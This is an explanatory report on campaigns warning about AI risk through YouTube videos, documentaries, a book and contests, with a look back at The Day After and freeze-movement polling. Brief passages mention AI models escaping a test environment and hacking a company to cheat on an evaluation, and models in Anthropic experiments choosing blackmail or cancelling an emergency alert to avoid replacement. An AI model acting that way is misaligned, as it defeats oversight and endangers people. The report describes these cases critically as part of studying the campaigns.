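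The signatories' reasons differ as much as the artists' did. The creator of Joseph's Machines cited an incident in July 2026, when AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a company to cheat on their evaluation. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the natural environment, and also worries about AI's effect on critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight AI-generated misinformation. An international slowdown might help with all of these, but only the first reason is about losing control of AI.

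Members of the public can also sign, giving a postcode so that the Center can send each signature to the right representative. The Center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn, but by early December it did not appear to have announced a total or a delivery. The 300 million is the audience the pledge might reach, and until the Center publishes a total, nobody outside it can tell how many of those people signed.

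### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI risk with more than 300,000 subscribers. He told the fellows in Berkeley about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and the video got ten million views.

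The detail very likely comes from tests Anthropic published in June 2025. In one fictional scenario, an executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a dangerously hot server room with little oxygen, and the AI could cancel the alert that would bring help. Many of the models cancelled it at least some of the time. Anthropic stressed how artificial the set-up was.

Spartz therefore had a source for his word. But nobody died or was in danger, and researchers had designed the situation to test whether a model would ever do such a thing. A title is too short to explain this. Viewers who watch the whole video can learn that it was a simulation, but most people who see a YouTube title never click on it, and many who do leave early. They are left with the impression that an AI murdered or tried to murder someone.

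Spartz's account is one anecdote, and YouTube sometimes revives a video for reasons its maker can't see. If he is right about the cause, anyone who relies on view counts should be worried, because the same video failed and then became a hit. Creators can change a title, watch the clicks, and keep whichever version does best. YouTube provides no such feedback on accuracy, so over many videos creators will tend to settle on the most alarming wording that a source can support. Spartz has since moved away from industry news towards stories about how AI might take over, because storytelling evokes "the most primal caveman emotion".

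SciShow softened the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. A critic points out in *Zebras all the way down* that Green read the statement aloud almost word for word but left out "extinction". Without that word, the signatories seem to be worried about AI in general, which is much easier to agree with.

Inaccuracy hurts a campaign more when its central claim is disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. They think such forecasts overestimate existing systems and underestimate how complicated the world is. A viewer who later learns that the "murder" happened in a fictional server room has a reason to side with those experts.

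### What a dollar buys

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, working with Chen, tried to compare AI safety channels by cost. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, took as his model GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar. His unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

He then divides by the cost of the work, including the creator's time, and counts any advertising revenue as a reduction in that cost.

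AI in Context, the YouTube channel of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent about $126,000 on its first big video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, including $75,200 of staff time. The video runs for a little over half an hour and has since passed ten million views. If we round its length to 30 minutes and assume, as Abramovitch usually does, that people watch a third of a video on average, that makes 100 million minutes watched, or about 790 minutes per dollar.

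That result is sensitive to how much of each video people watch. Michaël Trazzi, who runs the podcast and video channel The Inside View, said that viewers of his most popular podcasts watch only 12% on average. At 12%, the 790 minutes would fall to about 290. The result also depends on when the views are counted, because the money had been spent by the time the video came out, while views kept arriving for months.

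The three Qs are judgements about quality. Qa measures the quality of the audience. An average human being counts as 1, and Abramovitch suggests that an audience consisting only of the US president might count as a billion. Qf measures how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to specialise in AI safety. Qm measures how much the evaluator likes the message, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Abramovitch's example, an evaluator who most wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and cares half as much about "pause AI", gives a video calling for a pause a Qm of 0.5. A treaty campaign could reasonably reverse those scores, which would change the ranking of channels even if viewers behaved the same way.

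Trazzi objected to his scores and debated them with Abramovitch under the forum version of the piece, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. They first disputed the raw numbers. Abramovitch had estimated 18 minutes per dollar for Trazzi's TikTok account, while Trazzi calculated 389. Abramovitch had underestimated the minutes about tenfold, and the two disagreed about whether to count weeks that Trazzi had worked without pay. Trazzi's final count of minutes and Abramovitch's final figure for costs give 160 minutes per dollar. Applying the quality weights then changes the result substantially.

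| | Robert Miles on YouTube | The Inside View on TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $1 million | $26,000 |
| Estimated minutes watched | 31.6 million | 4.15 million |
| Minutes per dollar | 32 | 160 |
| Abramovitch's combined quality weight | 12 | 0.1 |
| Weighted minutes per dollar | 379 | 16 |

The TikTok account is five times as cost-effective as Miles before weighting, but Miles is about 24 times as cost-effective as the account afterwards. Trazzi thought his own weight should be 1, which would leave his figure at 160. He had first proposed 2, but halved it after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much.

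Miles's high weight came from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Abramovitch had met about 46 of the 50 at a regular social event or around Mox, a San Francisco venue popular with the AI safety community. He acknowledged that this biased the answers. The poll is decent evidence that Miles is good at recruiting researchers, but it has little bearing on whether he can persuade voters, whom a treaty campaign needs more.

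Abramovitch concluded that good channels deliver 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. He calculated that promoting a video through YouTube's advertising system or buying a Super Bowl advertisement yields about 8 minutes per dollar, though the Super Bowl figure rises to 24 if American viewers count triple. Paying people the average global income to watch would yield 10. These comparisons make the channels look better than they should, because he did not weight most of the alternatives for quality. Mox nevertheless used a similar figure, 120 minutes per dollar, to promote its own plan for a creator fellowship as "attention arbitrage". Chen disclosed an interest in the result, writing in the introduction that Manifund funds such videos and might fund more. Abramovitch published his spreadsheet and invited readers to enter their own weights.

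The formula does not account for what viewers believed before or after watching. Someone paid $6 to watch an hour of video would add 60 minutes to the total, even if they ignored it. The formula may even favour channels whose viewers already agree with them, since fans watch for longer. Qf does not measure persuasion either, because it is the evaluator's opinion of the video and involves no test of the viewers.

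One commenter, Lucia, wrote that the estimate measured consumption, not change in the world, and suggested tracing the whole path from spending to results. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argued that minutes are the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act. Trazzi had a little evidence on whether viewers acted. His most popular TikTok clip had 1.4 million views, 15.5% of which lasted to the end, and 11,000 people followed his account, fewer than one for every hundred views. Following an account is at least an action, but these followers may already have been worried about AI.

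Noah Wilson, who also wants a mass movement on AI safety, came closer to measuring persuasion in a pilot study, although he used text instead of video. He gave 100 Americans one of four readings on catastrophic risk, each about three minutes long, and then asked how it had affected them. About 79% said they were more concerned, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

The study's design can't support Wilson's conclusion that outreach works. He had no control group that read something unrelated, and he didn't ask participants about their views beforehand. He asked them directly whether the text had changed their minds, and people often give the answer they think a researcher wants. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and family. The differences in results between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance.

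Wilson's study does show that a proper test would be cheap. He recruited 80 of his participants through an online panel for $125.71, or about $1.57 each. At that rate, a test with 1,000 people, half watching a 15-minute video and half watching something unrelated, would cost roughly $8,000, which FLI's accelerator plans to spend in less than three days.

### Payment and sincerity

The most obvious objection to paying creators is that viewers trust a creator because they think the creator chose the subject. ControlAI publicly named SciShow as a partner, and Rational Animations described ControlAI's part in its script in some detail, so neither hid the arrangement. Viewers are less likely to notice grants and fellowships. A Frame fellow might make a video with no specific sponsor while living in free housing under a rule about what most of their videos must cover. American advertising rules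 require influencers to disclose payment for endorsing a product, but they apply less clearly to messages about policy.

Creators can fairly answer that sponsors pay for much of YouTube and that a paid message may still be true. But money affects what creators choose to talk about, even when they believe every word, and viewers may take a burst of videos on one subject as a sign that many people independently started to worry. ControlAI wants that kind of visible, shared concern. If much of it turned out to be sponsorship that viewers had missed, a sceptical legislator could dismiss the rest as well.

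Hank Green, by contrast, doubts the message. He said in a press statement that he takes a range of views on AI seriously, but "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'". He added that he is a very optimistic person and that the technology is very weird. He said he wants to expose his viewers to different opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI companies' hype, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

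A science presenter can report other people's fears without sharing them, and Green's interviews suggest that he means what he says about variety. The sponsor still gained from his reputation. Viewers of a video titled *We've Lost Control of AI* would reasonably assume that its presenter was worried, and an endorsement effect depends on that assumption. Few viewers will have read his statement, which came out about six months later. His doubts might also explain why the word "extinction" is absent, though nobody has shown this.

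### The "doomer" dispute

Critics on opposite sides make contradictory accusations against the campaigns. The video *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* describes ControlAI's message as industry propaganda. It argues that talk of hypothetical extinction distracts from disinformation and from holding AI companies to account, and makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are. It also disputes SciShow's comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project.

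It is odd to accuse a group that wants to outlaw the AI industry's main goal of raising the alarm to help AI companies. A better version of the charge concerns the movement's ties to those companies. Anthropic took early investment from two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, denied that campaigners raise the alarm to help the companies. But he also saw "a real risk" that many in the movement are too close to them and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

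Industry's allies say campaigners are out to damage American AI. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology. He is partly right that the campaigners are organised. The same few groups sponsor videos, give grants and hire the people whom Frame trains, and wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the wider cause over a decade, mostly on persuading institutions.

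The evidence is weaker for Sacks's claim that "doomers" caused the public's dislike of AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. If doomers were the cause, extinction ought to be near the top. Seismic has an interest in the subject, but this finding hardly makes its own side look good. Some of the creators do cover jobs, so the campaigns may have contributed a little to that worry, though workers have plenty of other reasons for it. Team Human noted that by September 2026 the heads of the four leading AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown, so the fear of moving too fast is no longer confined to outsiders.

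A more serious accusation followed a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Industry figures including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that someone using the alleged attacker's name had written about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Substack, a newsletter site.

A post about a book doesn't show that the book caused the attack. Violent people read all sorts of things, and the campaigns ask for laws and treaties. But if campaigners argue that their videos move people to act, they can't rule out that a video could move someone to act badly. When tens of millions of people hear that a few named executives may kill everyone, an attack could follow even if only one viewer in ten million reacts violently. The case gives campaigners a reason to tell viewers what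 lawful action they can take, and to be careful with words like "murder".

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, said the money on both sides had polarised the field. She said policymakers now see AI safety as a side to join or resist, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her complaint supports the critics who warned in 2023 that publicity would make the subject controversial.

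The industry side has far more to spend. Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reported in 2025 that Silicon Valley executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into political groups that favour AI. A super PAC is an American committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. At $100,000 a month, FLI's accelerator would take more than 80 years to spend $100 million. Meta and OpenAI, or people close to them, have backed such groups, which call their opponents "doomers".

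It is less clear how much industry groups pay creators, as opposed to buying advertisements and supporting candidates. They could pay them, since a channel that accepts sponsorship from a campaign can usually accept it from a company too. If they did so on a large scale, many viewers would see both messages, and the number of views a campaign bought would be an even poorer guide to what the public came to believe.

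## Films, books and competitions made to warn about AI

A campaign can commission a YouTube video in a few weeks, but a feature film takes years and often costs millions of dollars. Campaigners have therefore relied mostly on films others were already making. The main one is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Campaigners have commissioned smaller projects themselves, such as a contest won by a short film and a publicity drive for a book.

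### *The AI Doc*

Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for a documentary about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, directed *The AI Doc* with Charlie Tyrell. The distributor's page for the film lists five producers, including Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, who had made *Everything Everywhere All at Once* and later helped found the Creators Coalition on AI. Focus Features, which belongs to Universal, bought the worldwide rights in October 2024, a year before the Statement on Superintelligence. The film was commercial, and no treaty campaign appears to have had the final say over it.

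In the film, Roher tells Sam Altman that the project began when he tried an image generator and felt both terrified and impressed. He was also about to become a father. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he wondered what kind of world his children would inherit, and more than six months after the release he was still "really scared".

The journalist Decca Muldowney and the linguist Emily Bender, whom Roher interviewed, describe how he arranged the film in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026). In their account, Roher first talks to people who expect disaster and becomes convinced that misery or extinction is coming. His wife says she needs him to find some hope, so he talks to enthusiasts. He then looks for a path between the two extremes, concludes that the heads of the AI companies hold all the power, and interviews them.

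Many of the speakers are campaigners, including Connor Leahy of Torchbearer Community, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. The investor Reid Hoffman and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis are among the optimists. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speak for the companies. Roher also interviewed Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, who, like Bender, study the harm existing systems do.

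The film premiered at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026 and opened in cinemas two months later. It took $646,020 from 786 theatres in its opening weekend, or about $820 each, and about $1.27 million in total, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*. If tickets cost $12 on average, about 106,000 people saw it in a cinema. The SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored drew 17 times that many views.

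Each cinema viewer spends more time watching, though. If all 106,000 people stayed for the full 104 minutes, they watched 11 million minutes in total. Even if viewers of the 80,000 Hours video on superintelligence watched only a third of it on average, their total was still about nine times that.

Streaming has probably brought the film more viewers than cinemas did. It went to Peacock and later to Netflix, and Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced in September that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it. Like Team Human's 300 million subscribers, that is a potential audience, and the announcement gives no viewing figures. A reader in Australia replied that the film wasn't on any service they could use.

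### Turning viewers into supporters

The film ends with suggestions for getting involved and a link to a website, which has a button labelled "Demand a seat at the table". By early April, 6,948 people had signed up for the site's newsletter, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Theatres Show Apocalyptic-Yet-Optimistic New Movie, 'The AI Doc'*. That is roughly one sign-up for every 15 cinema tickets, a far higher rate than for the TikTok account that gained fewer than one follower per hundred views of its best clip.

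The comparison is biased in the film's favor. Self-selection is again a problem, because people who pay to see a documentary about AI are already more interested in the subject than people scrolling through TikTok. Some may also have signed up after seeing only a trailer. And subscribing to a newsletter takes much less effort than writing to a lawmaker.

Three co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology appear in *The AI Doc*, and the group built a larger campaign around the film. Its web page for people who have just watched the film offers a discussion guide, a policy report called the AI Roadmap, and an invitation to join the Human Movement, which the group describes as a way for ordinary people to get "a seat at the table". In September the group asked supporters to share the film with five people and host a screening. A nun who commented on that request said she had heard Harris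 and others talk about AI and the film at a Vatican-sponsored event in Rome in May. Campaigners with a film to discuss may get invitations that they would not get with a draft treaty, so box-office figures could understate the film's usefulness.

Only a small part of this campaign concerns an international agreement. The AI Roadmap and the Human Movement share seven principles, which cover safety testing, companies' legal responsibility, chatbots that imitate people, jobs, personal data, international limits and the balance of power. The sixth is that governments should agree on limits to AI and "must coordinate now", on the grounds that AI could become a weapon for surveillance, manipulation and destabilising other countries. None of the principles mentions superintelligence or calls for a pause.

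The September announcement also called for public pressure so that AI "is deployed thoughtfully to serve everyone". A treaty like the one MIRI has drafted would instead stop people from building the most advanced systems at all. A viewer who joins the Human Movement might support such a treaty or be satisfied with product testing and better rules for children.

Harris himself comes closer to the treaty campaigners' argument. He told Democracy Now! that AI development is like an arms race, and that the race will change once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs each side's fear of losing to a rival. On this view, a film can help bring about an agreement by frightening enough people in enough countries, even if it proposes no policy. But the fear would have to reach governments in both Washington and Beijing, and the film's recorded box office takings all come from the United States.

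Some viewers wanted more direction. One complained, in an online review quoted by a Slashdot commenter, that Roher interviewed three chief executives without asking what they would do to secure a good outcome. The reviewer found the closing advice to "get involved" unconvincing because it put the burden on the audience. One critic, writing for Mashable, guessed that viewers would "likely feel less helpless", which would matter because people who feel helpless have little reason to write to anyone.

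### The charge of hype

Bender says she gave Roher an interview because she thought he was trying to make sense of the debate for his audience. She and Muldowney now call his film "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". They argue that people who predict extinction and people who predict paradise both assume AI is or soon will be enormously powerful, and they accuse Roher of swinging between the two views without questioning that assumption.

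Muldowney and Bender cite one speaker in the film who says AI can make images "from scratch", although image generators depend on huge collections of pictures that people made, many of them taken without permission. Another speaker notes that language models pick up patterns in language, such as full stops at the ends of sentences, and concludes that AI can uncover the patterns of the whole universe. Nobody on screen challenges either statement. Muldowney and Bender also object that the film lumps very different products together, along with machines that do not exist.

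They also question Roher's story of his own journey. He presents the third round of interviews as a search for new voices, but many of the clips come from interviews viewers have already seen. Documentary makers routinely rearrange footage, but Roher asks the audience to trust him as a worried father working things out in front of them, and the reused interviews make that process look staged.

Some of this criticism is stronger than the rest. The remark about images is misleading, and artists who want payment for training data have good reason to resent it. But that doesn't affect whether a future system could escape human control. The two writers largely dismiss that possibility as the imagination of "unhinged" people, a word that is hard to apply to Yoshua Bengio, who is in the film and is one of the most cited scientists alive. Democracy Now! noted that AI-driven hacks and other incidents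 since the film's release have alarmed researchers further.

Muldowney and Bender, citing *Variety*, report that publicity staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed by the film. This is uncomfortable for campaigners such as the Center for Humane Technology, which hopes the film will create "massive public pressure" on those companies. The publicists may have liked it because it made their bosses look like thoughtful people in a difficult position. If so, some viewers may have left trusting the companies more.

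The film's supporters have mainly defended it by praising its fairness. A Sundance programmer introduced it as having "a strong sense of informational integrity", and Rotten Tomatoes counted 86% of 57 reviews as positive. Focus Features promoted it as a father-to-be's quest to understand "the most urgent challenge facing humanity today". Roher can reasonably say that he made a film about being frightened and confused, and that most viewers are confused too, which explains why he let people talk. But confused viewers are also the least able to spot a false claim that nobody corrects. The *New York Times* found parts of the film fascinating but the whole "more confusing than clarifying".

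### A rival documentary

Bender also appears in Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary she admires, which premiered at Sundance a day before *The AI Doc*. Veatch had joined a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator. She was horrified by its racist and sexist output, and by OpenAI's lack of interest when the problem came up. She then interviewed about three dozen experts. Her film traces machine learning back through statistics to the eugenics movement of the 19th and early 20th centuries, and covers the environmental damage and poor working conditions behind current products.

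Veatch's supporters organise much as Roher's do. Her film's website has a newsletter, a book club and a form for hosting a screening. Its address, notaidoc.com, may be a dig at Roher's film. Veatch's film is available on Amazon Prime and on a PBS YouTube channel.

Both documentaries could make viewers distrust AI companies, but only one gives them a reason to want a superintelligence treaty. Someone persuaded by Veatch might support limits on data centres and stronger labour law, and consider a ban on superintelligence a distraction or even free advertising. If pollsters asked both audiences whether the government should regulate AI more strictly, people who want quite different laws would give the same answer.

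### A contest and a book

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) backed *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about killer drones. In 2024 it ran a contest called Superintelligence Imagined, which offered five prizes of $10,000 for creative work that would teach the public what superintelligence is and what risks it carries.

The top prize went to *Writing Doom*, a short film by the British director Suzy Shepherd. The characters are television writers who have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next series. They propose the usual plots, in which the machine turns evil or somebody switches it off, and a newcomer who knows the field explains why a real superintelligence would not work like that. Most of the film is a debate in one room, which suits viewers who enjoy arguments. This format lets Shepherd have intelligent characters raise the audience's objections, which she can then answer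 one at a time.

A contest is a cheap way to commission work, because entrants contribute their own time and equipment and the sponsor pays only for the entries it likes best. FLI wrote the brief and chose the winner, so it did not have to edit anyone's script. The total prize fund of $50,000 was well under half of what 80,000 Hours spent on its first big video.

MIRI tried something similar on a smaller scale for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the summer before publication, it offered up to four prizes of $1,000, and some of $200, for advertisements it could use on a San Francisco billboard, in the Washington and New York subways, or elsewhere. It admitted that good designs were worth much more and called the money a thank-you to people donating their effort.

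Contestants posted drafts in public, and supporters tried to guess in the comments how strangers would react. Several thought most passers-by would either take the slogan "This is not a metaphor" as a metaphor anyway or wonder why anyone had denied it was one. Another warned that big red letters on a black background would look like a film or game poster, so people would take the warning for entertainment.

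The longest exchange was about a draft that said superintelligence was close. A member of MIRI's team objected that the book takes no firm view on dates. MIRI thinks the public hears every claim in an advertisement as equally confident, and will reject the whole message if one part turns out wrong. MIRI is much surer of what would happen than of when, so it wanted to leave the timing out. The designer, who had written a German book on the same subject, replied that people act only when they feel urgency. He would rather convince 20 people that the danger was real and near than convince 100 who felt no urgency.

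MIRI's caution is the opposite of the approach taken with the YouTube title, where "blackmail" became "murder". It makes sense for an organisation that expects to still be campaigning in five years. But neither side in the exchange tested its view, although showing two versions of a poster to a few hundred strangers would have cost very little.

The publishers also collected endorsements from Stephen Fry, the musician Grimes and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Fry and Grimes signed FLI's Statement about a month later. One person in the design discussion pointed out that the endorsers were only calling the book and the worry serious, not predicting when superintelligence would arrive. Another objected to a draft that quoted Emmett Shear as a "former OpenAI CEO" without the word "interim". Shear had held the job for about three days in November 2023.

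The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. It is impossible to say how much the posters or the famous names contributed, because the authors also gave many interviews and had their own following. People who buy a book with that title are also clearly self-selected.

### *Artificial*

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, a much more expensive film that no campaign requested, centres on the crisis that briefly put Shear in charge of OpenAI. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and within a week he had his job back. The film dramatises that week and OpenAI's rise before it, with Andrew Garfield as Altman and Yura Borisov as Ilya Sutskever, the scientist and co-founder who turned against him. Simon Rich, a former *Saturday Night Live* writer, wrote the script.

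Amazon MGM Studios developed *Artificial*, a $40 million film about OpenAI, but dropped it in June 2026, when it was nearly finished. In late February, Amazon had announced it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The independent distributor Neon bought the film after a bidding process, eleven days after news broke of Amazon's decision to drop it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon* (2026).

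Many people concluded that Amazon was protecting its new partner, OpenAI. Bogen (2026), in *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else*, states as fact that executives shelved *Artificial* because of Amazon's ties to OpenAI. The timing and the film's unflattering portrait of Altman give this some support. Amazon said only that the film would "be better served if it were released by a different studio".

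Dark Horizons' *Amazon Dumps Guadagnino's OpenAI Film* cited a report with another explanation. It said the film had become "significantly darker" than Rich's script and Guadagnino's pitch, and that the studio's head, Mike Hopkins, pulled it after seeing a completed cut. Screen Daily also wrote that Hopkins reportedly made the decision. According to TheWrap, Amazon said neither the subject nor the tone had anything to do with it.

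Amazon has therefore rejected both popular explanations without giving a specific one of its own. Poor early reactions do not seem to be the reason, since test audiences in Los Angeles responded warmly, according to trade reports summarised in a Washington Times (2026) article written with the help of AI. A studio can also have several reasons at once, and a darker film about a business partner is more awkward than a cheerful one.

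Netflix and Focus Features also declined to buy *Artificial*. Neither company refuses all films that warn about AI, since Focus had released *The AI Doc* earlier in the year and Netflix was soon to stream it. But *The AI Doc* let the chief executives speak for themselves, while *Artificial* has an actor play one of them as a schemer. That portrayal may have put buyers off, and so may the price.

The dispute gave the film a lot of publicity. Bogen wrote that its premiere at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026 was the most talked-about screening in the city that week. Neon plans to release the film on Christmas Day.

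Reviewers disagree about whether *Artificial* is a warning. *New York Film Festival Adds World Premieres of Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial'* (Green, 2026) reproduces the festival's description, which attributes an "AI crisis point" to "technocratic recklessness". Bogen described a sinister film in which Sutskever struggles almost alone to stop a dangerous tide. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, found it scary but sometimes quite funny, and stressed that it predicts "neither utopia nor dystopia". Rich told the premiere audience that he had worried about AI since a childhood friend warned him of its dangers. His concern resembles the campaigners', but he does not work for them.

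Cheshire left the film wondering whether anyone would want the planet's future in Altman's hands. A treaty campaigner would welcome that question, but the most natural answer is to put someone better in charge. The real Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose stated aim is to build superintelligence safely. The treaty MIRI has drafted would require both Sutskever, the film's hero, and Altman, its villain, to stop work.

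### Control and audience

Campaigns face a trade-off between saying exactly what they mean and reaching people who were not already listening.

| Work | Campaign's part in it | Audience | What it offers a treaty campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Writing Doom* | FLI wrote the brief and awarded the prize | Free online | A careful case that superintelligence is dangerous |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Two MIRI researchers wrote it and MIRI advertised it | Bestseller | An explicit demand for an international halt |
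| *The AI Doc* | Campaigners appear in it and built a campaign around it | About $1.27 million in cinemas, then streaming | Worry about AI, with international limits as one of seven principles |
| *Artificial* | None known | Cinemas from Christmas Day 2026 | Distrust of the people in charge |

A work that a campaign controls is easier to dismiss as propaganda. *Artificial* is harder to dismiss this way because a sceptic cannot say that a treaty group paid Guadagnino. *The AI Doc* is an intermediate case. Roher chose his own questions, but the campaign around the film gives critics a reason to treat him as an ally of the people he interviewed. Campaigners who promote someone else's film are also associated with its mistakes, and cannot re-edit it when someone like Bender points them out.

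A film's independence helps a campaign only if the film leads viewers to further discussion or action. Cinemas showing *Artificial* won't have discussion guides unless a campaign supplies them, and a studio hoping for Oscars may not welcome that. Campaigners could still do much of what the Center for Humane Technology did for *The AI Doc*, by holding events and offering journalists a guest who knows the real story.

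No published study appears to have measured how any of these works affected audiences' opinions. The test screenings of *Artificial* come closest, but studios use test screenings to find out whether people enjoyed a film and which characters they liked. Box-office takings, newsletter sign-ups and reviews don't measure changes in opinion either.

The film's effect would also be hard to separate from that of the news in a survey taken after Christmas. A month before the premiere, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Cheshire thought the resulting debate might make *Artificial* the most important drama of the year. The debate might equally make people more worried whether or not they see the film.

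*The AI Doc* would be easier to study, because anyone can now stream it at home. A researcher could run a randomised test with 1,000 people and question them again a month or two later. At the rate Noah Wilson paid his online panel, 104 minutes of viewing would cost around $54 a person, or $54,000 in all.

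## Earlier cases where films and celebrities met arms treaties

The best-known film said to have influenced an arms treaty is *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it in October 1983, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. Princess Diana walked through an Angolan minefield in January 1997, eleven months before 122 countries signed a ban on landmines. The order of events doesn't show that the film or Diana's walk caused either treaty. FLI tried something similar in 2017 with the film *Slaughterbots*, and no treaty on autonomous weapons has come into force since.

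### *The Day After* and the freeze movement

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. About 100 million people watched, the largest audience ever for a television film, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). The film follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear attack, after which most of them slowly die.

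ABC called the film apolitical. Its makers turned down help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union, and cut a reference to American missiles in Europe. But the director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions to "call Ronald Reagan a liar", since Reagan's officials had been suggesting that people could survive a nuclear war. One official had recommended digging ditches and covering them with doors and dirt.

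The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, was already large. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched in New York in June 1982, and in some polls eight in ten Americans supported a freeze. Activists got advance copies of the film and built a campaign around it, much as the Center for Humane Technology later did with *The AI Doc*. One campaigner said, "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue." Activists sent out kits for viewing parties and a manual for local members who might face reporters. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast.

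### What viewers thought afterwards

Researchers have studied the audience of *The Day After* far more closely than that of any film about AI. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) describes a national telephone survey on the night of the broadcast, with 510 interviews before the film and 418 after it. Support for a mutual nuclear freeze did not change, nor did opposition to one-sided disarmament or views on how likely or how terrible a nuclear war would be.

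Reagan's image improved after the film, although Meyer had hoped it would help to unseat him. Before the film, 47% of respondents declined to say whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, a leading Democratic candidate, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Afterwards, 58% declined. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the published version of the study, called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people support their leader more when they feel threatened.

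If the survey interviewed different people before and after the film, support for a freeze would have had to move by about five percentage points to stand out from chance in a sample of this size. The survey could easily have missed a real shift of three points, which would be three million people in an audience of 100 million.

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of attitudes to nuclear war, and *The Day After* was her largest single source of data. Researchers had questioned national, local and classroom samples at intervals from minutes to months after the broadcast. They repeatedly found no effect on what people wanted the government to do. One reason may be that 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left few people to persuade. Another may be that the film shows the results of a nuclear war without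 discussing any policy that might prevent one.

The film and the publicity around it made people think more about nuclear war, by their own account, though the effect faded within several weeks. People also became gloomier about medical care, food supplies and their own chances of survival. Fiske notes that the political scientists Feldman and Sigelman found the largest increases in thought and worry among less educated viewers. They also found that people thought about nuclear war more if they had read about the film or discussed it with others. In studies of an earlier documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, viewers similarly became more anxious but did not change their policy preferences.

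Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought the polls had missed much of the film's effect by focusing on government policy. They surveyed households two weeks before *The Day After* was broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. Respondents rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower than before, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. But they were also more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activity, especially if they had seen the film.

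Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this to the publicity, which is plausible, since magazines and news programmes had covered the film for weeks. The publicity also makes their results harder to interpret, because the non-viewers were the natural comparison group and had absorbed much of the same material. Some of the increase in worry may have had nothing to do with the film, since American missiles were about to arrive in Europe at the time.

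Viewers' intentions led to little visible action. Fiske found that people contacted antinuclear groups, but mainly for information, and that Congress and the newspapers did not receive a flood of letters or calls. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, mostly favourable, or roughly one for every 100,000 viewers. Hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

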